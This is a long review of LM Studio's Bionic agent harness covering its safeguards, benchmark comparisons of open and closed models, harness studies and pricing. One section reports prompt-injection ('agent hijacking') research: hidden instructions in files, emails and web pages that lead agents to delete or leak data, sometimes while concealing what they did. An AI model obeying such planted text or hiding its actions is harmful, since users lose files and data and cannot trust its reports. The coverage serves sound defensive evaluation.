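An agent can delete a contract even if the contract is kept private. Bionic limits this damage with a sandbox, checkpoints and approval prompts. The sandbox is meant to keep the agent away from the wrong files. Checkpoints let the user reverse a bad edit after it happens. Approval prompts make the agent wait for the user's permission before it acts, which protects against unwanted commands as long as the user reads the prompts.

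None of these safeguards is enough alone. An agent can still ruin a file inside a sandbox, and restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. Someone who gets fifty approval prompts in an hour will probably stop reading them.

### What the sandbox covers

In the launch post, LM Studio described the sandbox for Work projects as "keeping the rest of your computer and files safe". The company also said Bionic could "organize local directories", which requires access to folders on the user's disk.

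In early August, LM Studio's *Work Project* mentioned a "managed sandbox" but didn't explain what happened to files outside it. The newer version of the page separates project files, which include those the user drags into Bionic and those the agent creates, from external files, which stay where they are. When Bionic edits an external file, it changes the original, according to LM Studio. A file the user drags in is therefore presumably a copy. The launch claim holds for project files, but the agent can alter any external file the user gives it. LM Studio doesn't describe how the sandbox works, so its strength is hard to judge.

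Coding sessions have less protection. The user picks a real folder, and the agent can "run local shell commands" there, according to LM Studio's *Create Your First Project*. A shell command normally has the same permissions as the user, so it can also change files outside that folder unless something else stops it. Someone who works only with documents can leave coding abilities off, which should prevent the agent from running shell commands.

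### A file deleted by mistake

Suppose a user asks Bionic to tidy a folder of sixty files by deleting old drafts. The folder contains budget-final.xlsx, which a colleague abandoned in March, and budget.xlsx, which the colleague has updated ever since. The agent assumes from the names that budget.xlsx is the old draft and deletes it.

If the user dragged the folder into the project, the agent deletes only the project's copy. The user can go back to a checkpoint or drag the original in again. The project's copy matters more if Bionic created a spreadsheet itself, because there may be no other version on the disk. Working on a copy also leaves the user's original folder as messy as before, and Bionic can tidy that folder only if the user gives it access to the originals.

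If the agent deletes an external file such as budget.xlsx, it deletes the only copy. A checkpoint might restore it, but LM Studio doesn't specify whether checkpoints cover external files. It's safer to duplicate the folder first, or to ask Bionic to move old drafts to a subfolder instead of deleting them.

In a coding session, the agent might run the command `rm budget.xlsx`. On Macs and Linux computers, this deletes the file without moving it to the Trash. Few people keep their budgets in Git, but if someone has committed the file, Git can restore the committed version, though not any later changes.

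Checkpoints are also less dependable for shell commands. A harness can save a file before its own editing tool changes it, but it can't always determine in advance what a shell command will change, especially if the command starts another program. In Tabnine's coding agent, shell commands that modify files don't trigger checkpoints. LM Studio doesn't say how Bionic handles such commands. Anthropic warns that checkpoints in Claude Code don't replace version control, and that restoring one skips certain linked files.

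An approval prompt would show the user the command before it ran. That helps if the user knows which budget is current, but it's easy to miss one name in a command that deletes twenty files. LM Studio also tells users to review the agent's changes and command output before keeping the changes. This review works well for edits, which Bionic marks line by line, but badly for deletions, because a successful `rm` command prints nothing.

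### Changes since the launch

Element Labs has adjusted these safeguards several times. On 22 July, LM Studio announced "safer handling of destructive Git commands", but did not say whether Bionic blocks these commands or asks first. Git can usually restore earlier work, but it has no copy of the uncommitted changes that `git reset --hard` discards or the unrecorded files that `git clean` can delete.

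Since 27 August, the app has been able to clear some commands without asking the user, according to LM Studio.

Version 1.1.4, released on 17 September, added approval prompts for file operations that exceed the checkpoint limits, according to the older entries in LM Studio's *Bionic 1.2.1*. The company doesn't specify the limits. They probably concern the size or number of files, since copying a 50-gigabyte video folder before every change would soon fill the disk. Asking for approval makes sense here because the operation may be impossible to undo.

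The same version fixed wildcard entries in the rules that control which websites Bionic may open. A wildcard entry covers many addresses, such as every page on a company's site. It's unclear whether the faulty entries had allowed too many sites or too few.

In November, Element Labs updated Bionic so that approvals given in one session carry over to its forks, and users can let the agent read or operate other sessions without asking. Users can also roll back messages that another session sent, according to LM Studio's *Bionic 1.2.4* (2026). This is useful because nobody may be watching when one background session gives another a bad instruction. But sessions in the same project share files, and LM Studio doesn't explain how rolling back one session affects newer work from another.

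### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

An attacker can use prompt injection to deliberately cause a loss like the accidental one in the budget example. The attacker puts instructions in a file, an email or a web page and waits for an agent to read them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the US government, calls this "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists stealing a user's sensitive data and running malicious code as possible results.

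The attack works because the model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the text of a downloaded invoice as tokens in a single context. Developers train models to give more weight to the user than to a document, but a model can still mistake a sentence in the document for part of its task. An invoice in the example's folder could contain hidden instructions to delete budgets and still look ordinary to the user.

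The safeguards against mistakes also limit this kind of damage. If the agent has only copies of the files, the original budget stays intact. But a checkpoint can't undo a leak, so protection against data theft has to be in place before the agent acts.

### How often open and closed models obey

The newest official comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. It is relevant to Bionic because LM Studio recommended GLM-5.2 at launch. CAISI placed each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, which contained hidden instructions for four malicious tasks. For each model, task and type of data, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks in one set of trials, then measured that attack's success in another. None of the selected attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

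CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test used only one malicious task, one type of data and five runs, so it's weak evidence about the size of the gap. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

CAISI ran the open models on its own servers without extra safeguards, while the closed models had their makers' usual protections. The test therefore compares what users of each kind of model would get, and some of the closed models' advantage may come from those protections. CAISI is also part of an American effort to lead in AI, which is a reason for some caution about results that favour American models, but it reported GLM-5.2's good result plainly. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models "far more susceptible"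 to hijacking than the leading American ones, so at least one Chinese company seems to have improved on that.

Official testing is less helpful for judging how easily someone can hijack Kimi K3, the largest open model in Bionic's cloud. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused instead on how well the model can attack computer systems.

GLM-5.2 is also far too large for most home computers. *AutoPI* (November 2026) compares Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model that the researchers ran locally, with Anthropic's closed Haiku 5.5. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with tools such as email and banking, the standard injections succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with Qwen and 4.1% with Haiku. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show a general difference between open and closed models.

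A larger comparison found almost no difference between open and closed models. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 tasks that involved running commands, such as fixing bugs and organising files. They planted 56 kinds of attack in file contents, file names, terminal output and other places the agent would look. Another model judged whether the agents had obeyed in 26,220 attacks without added defences. The attacks' average success rate works out at 20.2% against the seven open models and 19.2% against the twelve closed ones.

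Even that small gap is doubtful because the lowest rate for any model, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit cut short. Without that model, the average for closed models rises to 20.7%. Rates varied much more between individual models than between the two groups. Among the open models, they ranged from 10.4% for Qwen3-4B to 29.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, while the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed 41.9% of the time. However, many of the models are old, and the open ones are all much smaller than GLM-5.2.

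*INFUSE* also suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in a simple harness, using the same models in Claude Code or Codex, and only 102 worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original harness too, but the drop is large. None of these studies tested Bionic, so its users can't assume that a model's published attack success rate reflects their own risk.

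As a defence, a harness can explicitly instruct the model not to follow commands found in files. This reduced the average success rate of a set of especially effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, the task completion rate of Gemma 3 12B, which fits on a 24 GB laptop, fell by 16.9 percentage points. Bionic's instructions aren't public. Users could put a similar warning in AGENTS.md, although the study didn't test that.

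Closed models are vulnerable too. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training mattered more than its general ability, so picking the most capable model in Bionic's menu isn't a reliable defence. These rates aren't comparable with those in *INFUSE*, because an attack counted here only if the agent also concealed what it had done.

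### Why a local model doesn't remove the risk

Malicious instructions reach the agent through the text it reads, and a model processes that text the same way on a laptop as on a rented server. The open models in *INFUSE* ran on a local server and still followed the malicious instructions in about one attack in five. Disconnecting the computer from the internet would stop an agent from sending a file to an attacker, but the agent could still delete the file.

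Local users have fewer outside companies that could leak their data, but they don't get the filters that some cloud services put around a model. Their risk depends largely on what they let the agent read and do. If a user asks about a stranger's PDF in a session with no coding abilities, web search or connected accounts, the agent has few ways to carry out an instruction hidden in the file.

Connected accounts deserve particular care because other people can put text in them. CAISI hid its attacks in the same kinds of data that Bionic's Google connectors bring in. Once Gmail is connected, anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the agent may read. If the same session can run shell commands, a hijacked agent could also act on the user's files.

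## How well Bionic works with open models

The case for Bionic rests on four claims: open models can now do agentic work, a harness fitted to them gets better results from them, they will keep improving, and privacy or lower cost makes up for their remaining gap with the best closed models. Any of these claims could be true of Kimi K3 on a rented server but false of a small model on a laptop, so the two need separate evidence.

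In the launch post, LM Studio said that Bionic's agent "excels at coding and document work". The company hasn't published a benchmark to support this, and nobody else seems to have published one either. The best evidence comes from tests of the same models in other harnesses and from a few people's experience.

### Scores of the largest open models

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores when it released the model in August, beside those of Kimi K3 and three of the strongest closed models at the time. The last row is a rating, and the others are percentages.

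| Benchmark | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 17.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam (command line) | 27.6 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 76.5 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| GDPval-AA 2 | 1682 | 1769 | 1588 | 1743 | 1730 |

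In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands in an isolated container, and a separate program checks what it produced. Z.ai allowed up to 600 turns and ten hours per task, and averaged three runs. DeepSWE covers software engineering, with a six-hour limit. The command-line version of Agents' Last Exam has 105 tasks, most with a four-hour limit. Toolathlon involves long tasks with many outside tools, so it resembles a Bionic session with several MCP servers. GDPval-AA is closest to Bionic's document work. For this test, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has models produce work such as reports and spreadsheets, compares the results in pairs, and turns the outcomes into a chess-style rating.

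On three of the five tests, an open model came first or was less than a point behind. GPT-5.6 Sol led the other two. Kimi K3 was about five points behind it on DeepSWE and solved half as many tasks on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The older Terminal-Bench 2.1 doesn't show this gap, because all five models scored between 85.0 and 88.8. When every good model passes a benchmark, open models will look as if they've caught up, whether or not they have. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one set of tests, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era".

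The table also shows how much the GLM models improved in Bionic's first weeks. GLM-5.2, which LM Studio recommended at launch, scored 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 46.2 on DeepSWE. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 and 66.9. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic had built its business on. By contrast, they wrote, nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, an open model that drew wide attention in early 2025, for economically valuable work.

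Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October and published its weights on 4 November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, reproduced Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with newer closed models.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
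|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 75.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam (command line) | 44.2 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 44.2 | – |
| GDPval-AA 2.1 | 1846 | 1650 | 1866 | 1573 | 1754 |
| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 40.0 |

According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of realistic terminal tasks with limited computing resources and strict tests. On this benchmark, K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Opus 5.5. On the document-work rating it is 20 points behind, so Opus 5.5's work would win about 53% of direct comparisons. A difference that small hardly matters to someone who wants a bug fixed or a memo drafted. But the best closed model does much better on ProgramBench, which involves writing whole programs, and on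 scientific work in the terminal.

The models Bionic's cloud is known to offer are K3 and GLM-5.3, so K3.1 Pro's scores may not apply to Bionic users. However, Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro through its own platform, and Bionic might be able to use it through its experimental connection to outside services.

Satisfying real users is also harder than doing well on benchmarks. Agent Arena uses data from real agent sessions, including more than 17,500 for K3.1 Pro. It looks at whether users confirm that a task is finished, praise or complain, or correct the agent, and at how often the agent's shell commands fail. It then estimates how far each model is above or below average. 问舟 reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but only 13th overall, at 5.1% above average. K3 was 0.9% above average overall but 4.5% below average for shell command reliability.

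A model can match Opus 5.5 on a benchmark and still rank 13th with users because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a fixed test, while people leave out details and change their minds halfway through. Bionic users do the same, so Agent Arena is probably the better guide for them.

### How many months behind

The gap between open and closed models varies by benchmark, so several researchers measure it in time instead. They take the best open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it.

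*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days open models trail closed ones, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The open model K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The calculation covers only publicly available models, and the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

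With this method, a model's lag grows by a day every day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later. Kimi K3 started 95 days behind. LM Studio added it to Bionic on 27 July, so by 3 December it was at least 220 days behind. People who stay with one open model fall behind faster than the headline figure suggests, though the model doesn't get worse.

Other estimates of the lag range from four to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found an average lag of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. The lag is longer for cyberattack and defence skills. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7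 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 is the best open model in that field and matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Open models compare best with closed ones right after a big open release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, second only to Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

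### Models that fit on a laptop

All of this concerns models that hardly anyone can run at home. Z.ai and Moonshot left models of about 30 billion parameters out of their tables, and no current agent benchmark seems to compare one with the best closed models. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B and the closed Qwen3.7-Plus, which was one of the company's strongest models as recently as May. That's impressive for a model of its size, but Qwen3.7-Plus was never the best closed model available.

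SvelteBench does include both sizes. It measures how often models' first attempts at writing small components for the web framework Svelte pass. Gemma 4 31B gets 100%, slightly more than Kimi K3.1 Pro (97.8%) or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (98.9%). But 39 models get 100%, so the test is too easy to rank them, and writing one component is a much smaller job than working through a folder of code for an hour. The most useful result for Bionic users is that Inkling-2-Mini scored 97.8% on its maker's service and 94.4% as a 4-bit quantized version on someone's own computer.

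Simon Willison's experience is more informative about agent work. In August he ran a 17 GB, 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B in LM Studio on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI. He connected the model to Pi, an open-source harness he chose because its instructions are short (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). When he asked how authentication worked in Datasette, his software project, the agent opened a series of files and gave what he called a "very solid" answer. He then asked for a program to convert the session's log into a readable document, and the agent wrote and tested one that did exactly what he needed.

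Qwen3.8-27B was slow at its default setting, which is its highest reasoning effort. Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes, and the model generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of drawing. With reasoning off, the same request took a little over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. He saw the same trade-off with a small web tool for marking objects in photographs with boxes. With full reasoning, the model built a tool that worked on the first try and included a demonstration scene he hadn't requested. The version built without reasoning put the boxes in the wrong places.

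Willison concluded that he could use the model every day if it were faster. He got 15 to 30 tokens per second in LM Studio, though speculative decoding in another engine was about 72% faster. Pedal Assist Coding had a similar experience before switching to a faster engine. Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some work. A programmer can tolerate that on an overnight task, but not easily when waiting to check each change. Each report comes from a single user, and neither user was running Bionic.

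Bitdoze tested an early version of Bionic on a Mac Mini with an M4 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory. The reviewer chose Gemma 4 E2B, a model of about 4 GB, because a bigger model with a long context would soon have filled the memory. The main task was to build a portfolio website with several sections, using the web framework Astro. The agent planned the work, created files and tried to build the site, but it left out imports, failed to assemble the components into pages, and showed little knowledge of Astro. When the reviewer asked for a single plain HTML page instead, the agent still struggled to create a clean file, and it ran slower than the reviewer expected for such a small model.

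The same model did better on easier tasks. It described an uploaded image quickly and accurately, and it read a video transcript once it had the file's location. The reviewer found Bionic more practical for such tasks on limited hardware, since answering a question about a document doesn't require a long chain of correct steps.

The test shows that Bionic can run its loop with a tiny model, but that a tiny model can't build a website. The reviewer recommended Qwen3.6-27B for better local coding but didn't report testing it. Willison's trial suggests that a model of that size would have done much better. Together, the two accounts put the minimum size for useful local coding between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

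For people who can afford it, a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory is a middle ground between a laptop and cloud servers. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, called it "a dream machine for local AI agents". For everyone else, there is good evidence that open models can now do agentic work in the cloud, and they can do shorter tasks on a good laptop if the user is patient.

### What changes when only the harness changes

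Researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the harness to find out whether a harness fitted to open models improves their results. Many did this in 2026, and their results vary widely. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) collects several. Two studies found differences of 23.8 and 27.4 points between the best and worst harness. But in Agents' Last Exam, five harnesses differed by only 4.9 points, while twelve models in one harness differed by 16.8. Most of those were single runs, so part of any difference may be chance.

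The most relevant experiment for Bionic's cloud users is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), because it tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 themselves. It ran both models on programming tasks in three harnesses (Pi, OpenCode and the very simple mini-swe-agent). Of the six comparisons between two harnesses with the same model, only one showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. In an analysis of 642 tasks that also included a third model, Inkling, the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7%, and the task for 32%.

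The harness did change how much text Kimi K3 used, from 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi to 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. Cloud users pay by usage, so an efficient harness could save a K3 user a lot of money even if it didn't solve any more tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had about twice the odds of success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) similarly found that many of the failures it examined came at the very end, when the agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished. A harness can help by returning the error from a failed command or test in a form the model can use. The paper also warns that the harness from a model's own maker isn't always the best one for it, so an independent product like Bionic could compete.

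With small models and short context windows, the harness makes a much bigger difference. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a coding agent with a window of only 20,480 tokens, about what a 24 GB computer might allow. One version of the harness sent the model the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also improved, with no further tuning. Bionic addresses the same problem by using summaries to save space and, now, by keeping long command output outside the conversation. Its method is different, so the gain may be smaller or larger.

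*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) fitted the harness to one job. A small model kept failing at a budget-approval task when it had a broad set of tools and had to plan everything itself. After 23 rounds of automatic adjustments, the harness offered fewer tools, gave the model written steps to follow, and kept it from getting stuck in loops. The small model then did as well as a frontier model at 8% of the cost. A Bionic user can do part of this by hand, by writing a skill with exact steps and switching off tools the task doesn't need. But the result applies to one repetitive job, and a general-purpose agent has to handle whatever the user asks.

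*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested what a better harness changes, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. On text classification, the model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. The number of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. The gain was larger when the model had to look things up. On a question that needed two searches, with the second depending on the first, the improved harness led the model to search for the right thing. It found the relevant text in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. These results suggest that a better harness can help by getting a model the information it lacks, rather than by making it more capable.

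This does not mean that open models gain more than closed ones. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), agents attempted simulated household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. A richer harness raised the success rate of OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Mini from 28.1% to 68.3%. One open model's rate rose more than tenfold, from 1.3% to 13.9%, but it still failed most of the time.

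*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five local harnesses with open models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and found that the choice of harness affected whether a run produced any finished work. It argues that developers built the harnesses people install at home with much larger models in mind. Bionic would have a real advantage if Element Labs has built it around the weaknesses of small models. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the better harness for one model can be the worse one for another, so only a test of Bionic with models of this size could confirm that advantage.

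### "Just another harness"

On launch day, commenters in minimaxir's thread doubted that Bionic offered anything new. One wrote that it seemed at first glance "like just another harness". Another thought combining the harness and interface in one app was a mistake because users can't replace the weaker of the two. That commenter said OpenCode already worked well enough with both small and large models.

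The natural comparison is with OpenCode, an open-source agent that people mostly use in a terminal, although according to a commenter it also has a desktop app in beta. It works with local models through LM Studio or Ollama, and with many cloud providers. Bitdoze's reviewer preferred Bionic for private chat, notes and images, but considered OpenCode more flexible and still used OpenCode or Codex with a strong model for serious coding. The comparison needs repeating because the review was done in July, before Element Labs merged the two project types and added skills and remote agents.

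Bionic's defenders, including minimaxir, replied that it is easier to set up than a separate server and harness. One defender called LM Studio the closest thing to "plug-and-play" among local model servers, and argued that a harness that worked well with it was therefore worth having, though not "earth shattering". One sceptic answered that anyone who couldn't type in a server address would also fail to get good code from a local model, and would return to Codex or Claude Code within 15 minutes.

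The sceptic is too harsh, because the address is only the first of many settings. Even Willison, an expert, ran into trouble with Qwen3.8-27B when the model used up LM Studio's default context window of 8,192 tokens before it finished thinking. An app that chose sensible values for the window and the reasoning effort would save beginners from failures they couldn't diagnose. But minimaxir admitted that Bionic's model menu, which is the same as LM Studio's, can overwhelm people who don't know what to look for. Picking the wrong model does more harm than picking the wrong harness, so choosing a model is the step that most needs to be easy.

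The objection is largely right about results for someone who uses K3 or GLM-5.3. If three quite different harnesses solve nearly the same number of tasks with those models, Bionic probably would too, so the user can choose it for its document tools, voice input or appearance. The objection is weaker for local models, where the harness can determine whether the agent finishes, but there is also the least evidence in Bionic's favour with those models.

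### Whether open models will keep improving

Open models have done well over the past year, especially small ones. In April, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, which it said beat its previous open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B, on all the major coding benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, noted that the older model was an 807 GB download and the new one 55.6 GB. Qwen3.8-27B replaced Qwen3.6-27B less than four months later. When Willison tried Ornith-1.0 with Pi in June, it handled long series of tool calls well, and he could easily get it to search his code.

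Two of the biggest improvements among large models came from training an existing base model further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely this way from GLM-5.2's base, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro the same way from K3, about three months after K3's release. This is faster than training a new base model, which helps explain why new versions have come so often.

It's less clear that open models will catch up. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from September, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But such projections can be wrong. In June, Dborin extended a trend in the Intelligence Index and found that the gap would close around 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the result, because the average across all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. Raschka measured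 a gap of 93 days on that date.

The supply of computing power is a bigger worry, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Chinese labs had rented Nvidia chips abroad to get around import limits. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that if Moonshot completely lost access to chips abroad, it would expect to go a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now.

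By Raschka's method, if no better open model appeared for six months after K3.1 Pro, its lag would grow from 64 days to about 246. After a year, it would be 429 days, or 14 months. Further training could improve existing models in the meantime, but Kimi credits K3.1 Pro's progress to a substantial increase in computing power for that kind of training, so the rule would slow this down as well.

That's close to the worst case. The forecast depends on Moonshot losing all access, but the rule allows licences. It also depends on other companies stopping, and Amazon and Meta aren't subject to the restriction. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so even if every Chinese lab had stopped that day, the best American open model would have been about six months behind the closed ones. Small models also take much less computing power to train than K3, although their makers often train them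 to imitate larger ones. A ban on open weights would have done more damage, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated one during the summer but decided against it.

Open models will therefore probably keep improving, perhaps more slowly and with a larger share coming from American developers. Even if progress stopped, the weights people have already downloaded would keep working, so Bionic could still do everything it does today.

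### Whether the gap is worth accepting

Mozilla argues that the gap is acceptable because many tasks are too short for it to matter. It compares models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours. Open models lag by 4.4 months and closed models double their horizon every 5.5 months, so the closed horizon is 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The matching open model would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that for anything under eight hours, "either model does the job".

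On tasks that take a person seven hours, the open model fails half the time, and the closed model fails less often. But most of what people ask Bionic to do, such as writing a decision memo or setting a new upload limit, would take a person well under a day. On tasks of an hour or two, both kinds of model should succeed most of the time, and the user can check the result fairly quickly.

These figures describe the largest open models, but the strongest privacy argument applies to models run locally. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 in the cloud sends their text off their computer and has to trust LM Studio's promises, much as they would have to trust OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Running a model locally keeps the text on the computer, but local models are much slower and much less capable, by an amount that is mostly unmeasured. Mendes (2026), in *LM Studio Bionic adds support for Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3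 model*, wrote that the cloud models offer reasoning and tool use that smaller local ones can't offer "(yet)".

A lawyer who isn't allowed to send a client's contract to any outside company has to choose between a local agent and no agent, so slow responses and even Qwen3.8-27B's limits are easy to accept. A programmer working on public code has no such restriction and will probably want the strongest model available. Most people are somewhere in between, and Bionic makes it fairly easy for them to compare their options. They can fork a session, give the same task to a local model and a cloud model in the same harness, and see whether the difference matters for their work.

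## What Bionic costs and how LM Studio earns money

Bionic is free for people who use only local models. LM Studio charges for the models in its cloud, and a month of the same coding work could cost $6 or more than $100, depending on the model.

### The three plans

These were LM Studio's plans in late November 2026:

| Plan | Price per month | Models | LM Link devices | Web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
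| Free | 0 dollars | Local | 5 | Limited search |
| Bionic+ | 20 dollars | Local, and open models in the cloud | 20 | Search and page extraction |
| Pro | 100 dollars | The same, and two closed models | 100 | Search and page extraction |

Every plan includes the agent and offline voice transcription. Both paid plans also offer "discounted bulk tokens", though LM Studio doesn't say how large the discount is. Pro subscribers get new features early.

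Pro costs five times as much as Bionic+ and has five times the usage limits, so it's no cheaper per unit of use. The pricing page doesn't list how many tokens either plan allows, so buyers can't tell whether $20 a month gets them more or less than $20 worth of tokens at list prices.

The plans seem to be newer than the app. In the July launch post, LM Studio mentioned no plans or prices and told users of cloud models to set up billing. *Set Up Billing and Add Credits* still describes a prepaid system, in which users buy credits and Bionic draws on the balance. By 23 August, the company's terms covered both subscriptions and credits. It isn't clear whether people can still buy credits without subscribing.

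### Credits and token prices

According to LM Studio's *Understand Credits and Usage*, Bionic uses credits only when a session runs a cloud model, and how many depends on the model and the number of tokens it processes. Models on the user's own computer, or on another machine connected through LM Link, don't use credits.

Cloud models usually have three prices: for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the server has already processed and still holds in its KV cache. It costs less because the server can skip most of the work. OpenAI gives a formula for its own models that also fits LM Studio's prices:

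Charge = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

The table applies it to a month of coding in which the agent reads 100 million tokens and writes 2 million, including its reasoning. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Month with no caching | Month with 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 16.00 | 6.40 |
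| GLM-5.3 (open) | 0.70 | 0.07 | 2.20 | 74.40 | 24.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 330.00 | 114.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 220.00 | 78.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 440.00 | 156.00 |

The prices in the first two rows come from LM Studio's *GLM-5.3-Flash* and its page for GLM-5.3. 9to5Mac reported the Kimi K3 price in July, and it may have changed since. The closed models' prices are what their makers charge developers directly, as listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and by Anthropic. LM Studio includes some use of both closed models in Pro, where it calls the OpenAI model GPT Sol 6.1.

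### What caching saves

Most of an agent's input is repeated text. In the earlier example of an agent that read eight files, repeats made up 81% of the input tokens, and Anthropic's pricing example for a coding session assumes 80%. At that share, caching cuts the month's cost by 60 to 68%, depending on the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge extra to put text into the cache. For Opus 5.5, new input normally costs $4 per million tokens, but it costs $5 if cached for five minutes and $8 if cached for an hour. The table assumes the five-minute cache. With that option, a programmer who stops for ten minutes to read the agent's changes could have to pay for the whole conversation again.

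Kimi K3 costs less than Opus 5.5 for new input but more for cached input, so its price advantage shrinks in long sessions. If 95% of the input were cached, the month would cost about $74 with K3 and $84 with Opus. Each step also costs more as a conversation grows. When K3's million-token window is full, each call costs at least $0.30 if all the input is cached and at least $3 if none is.

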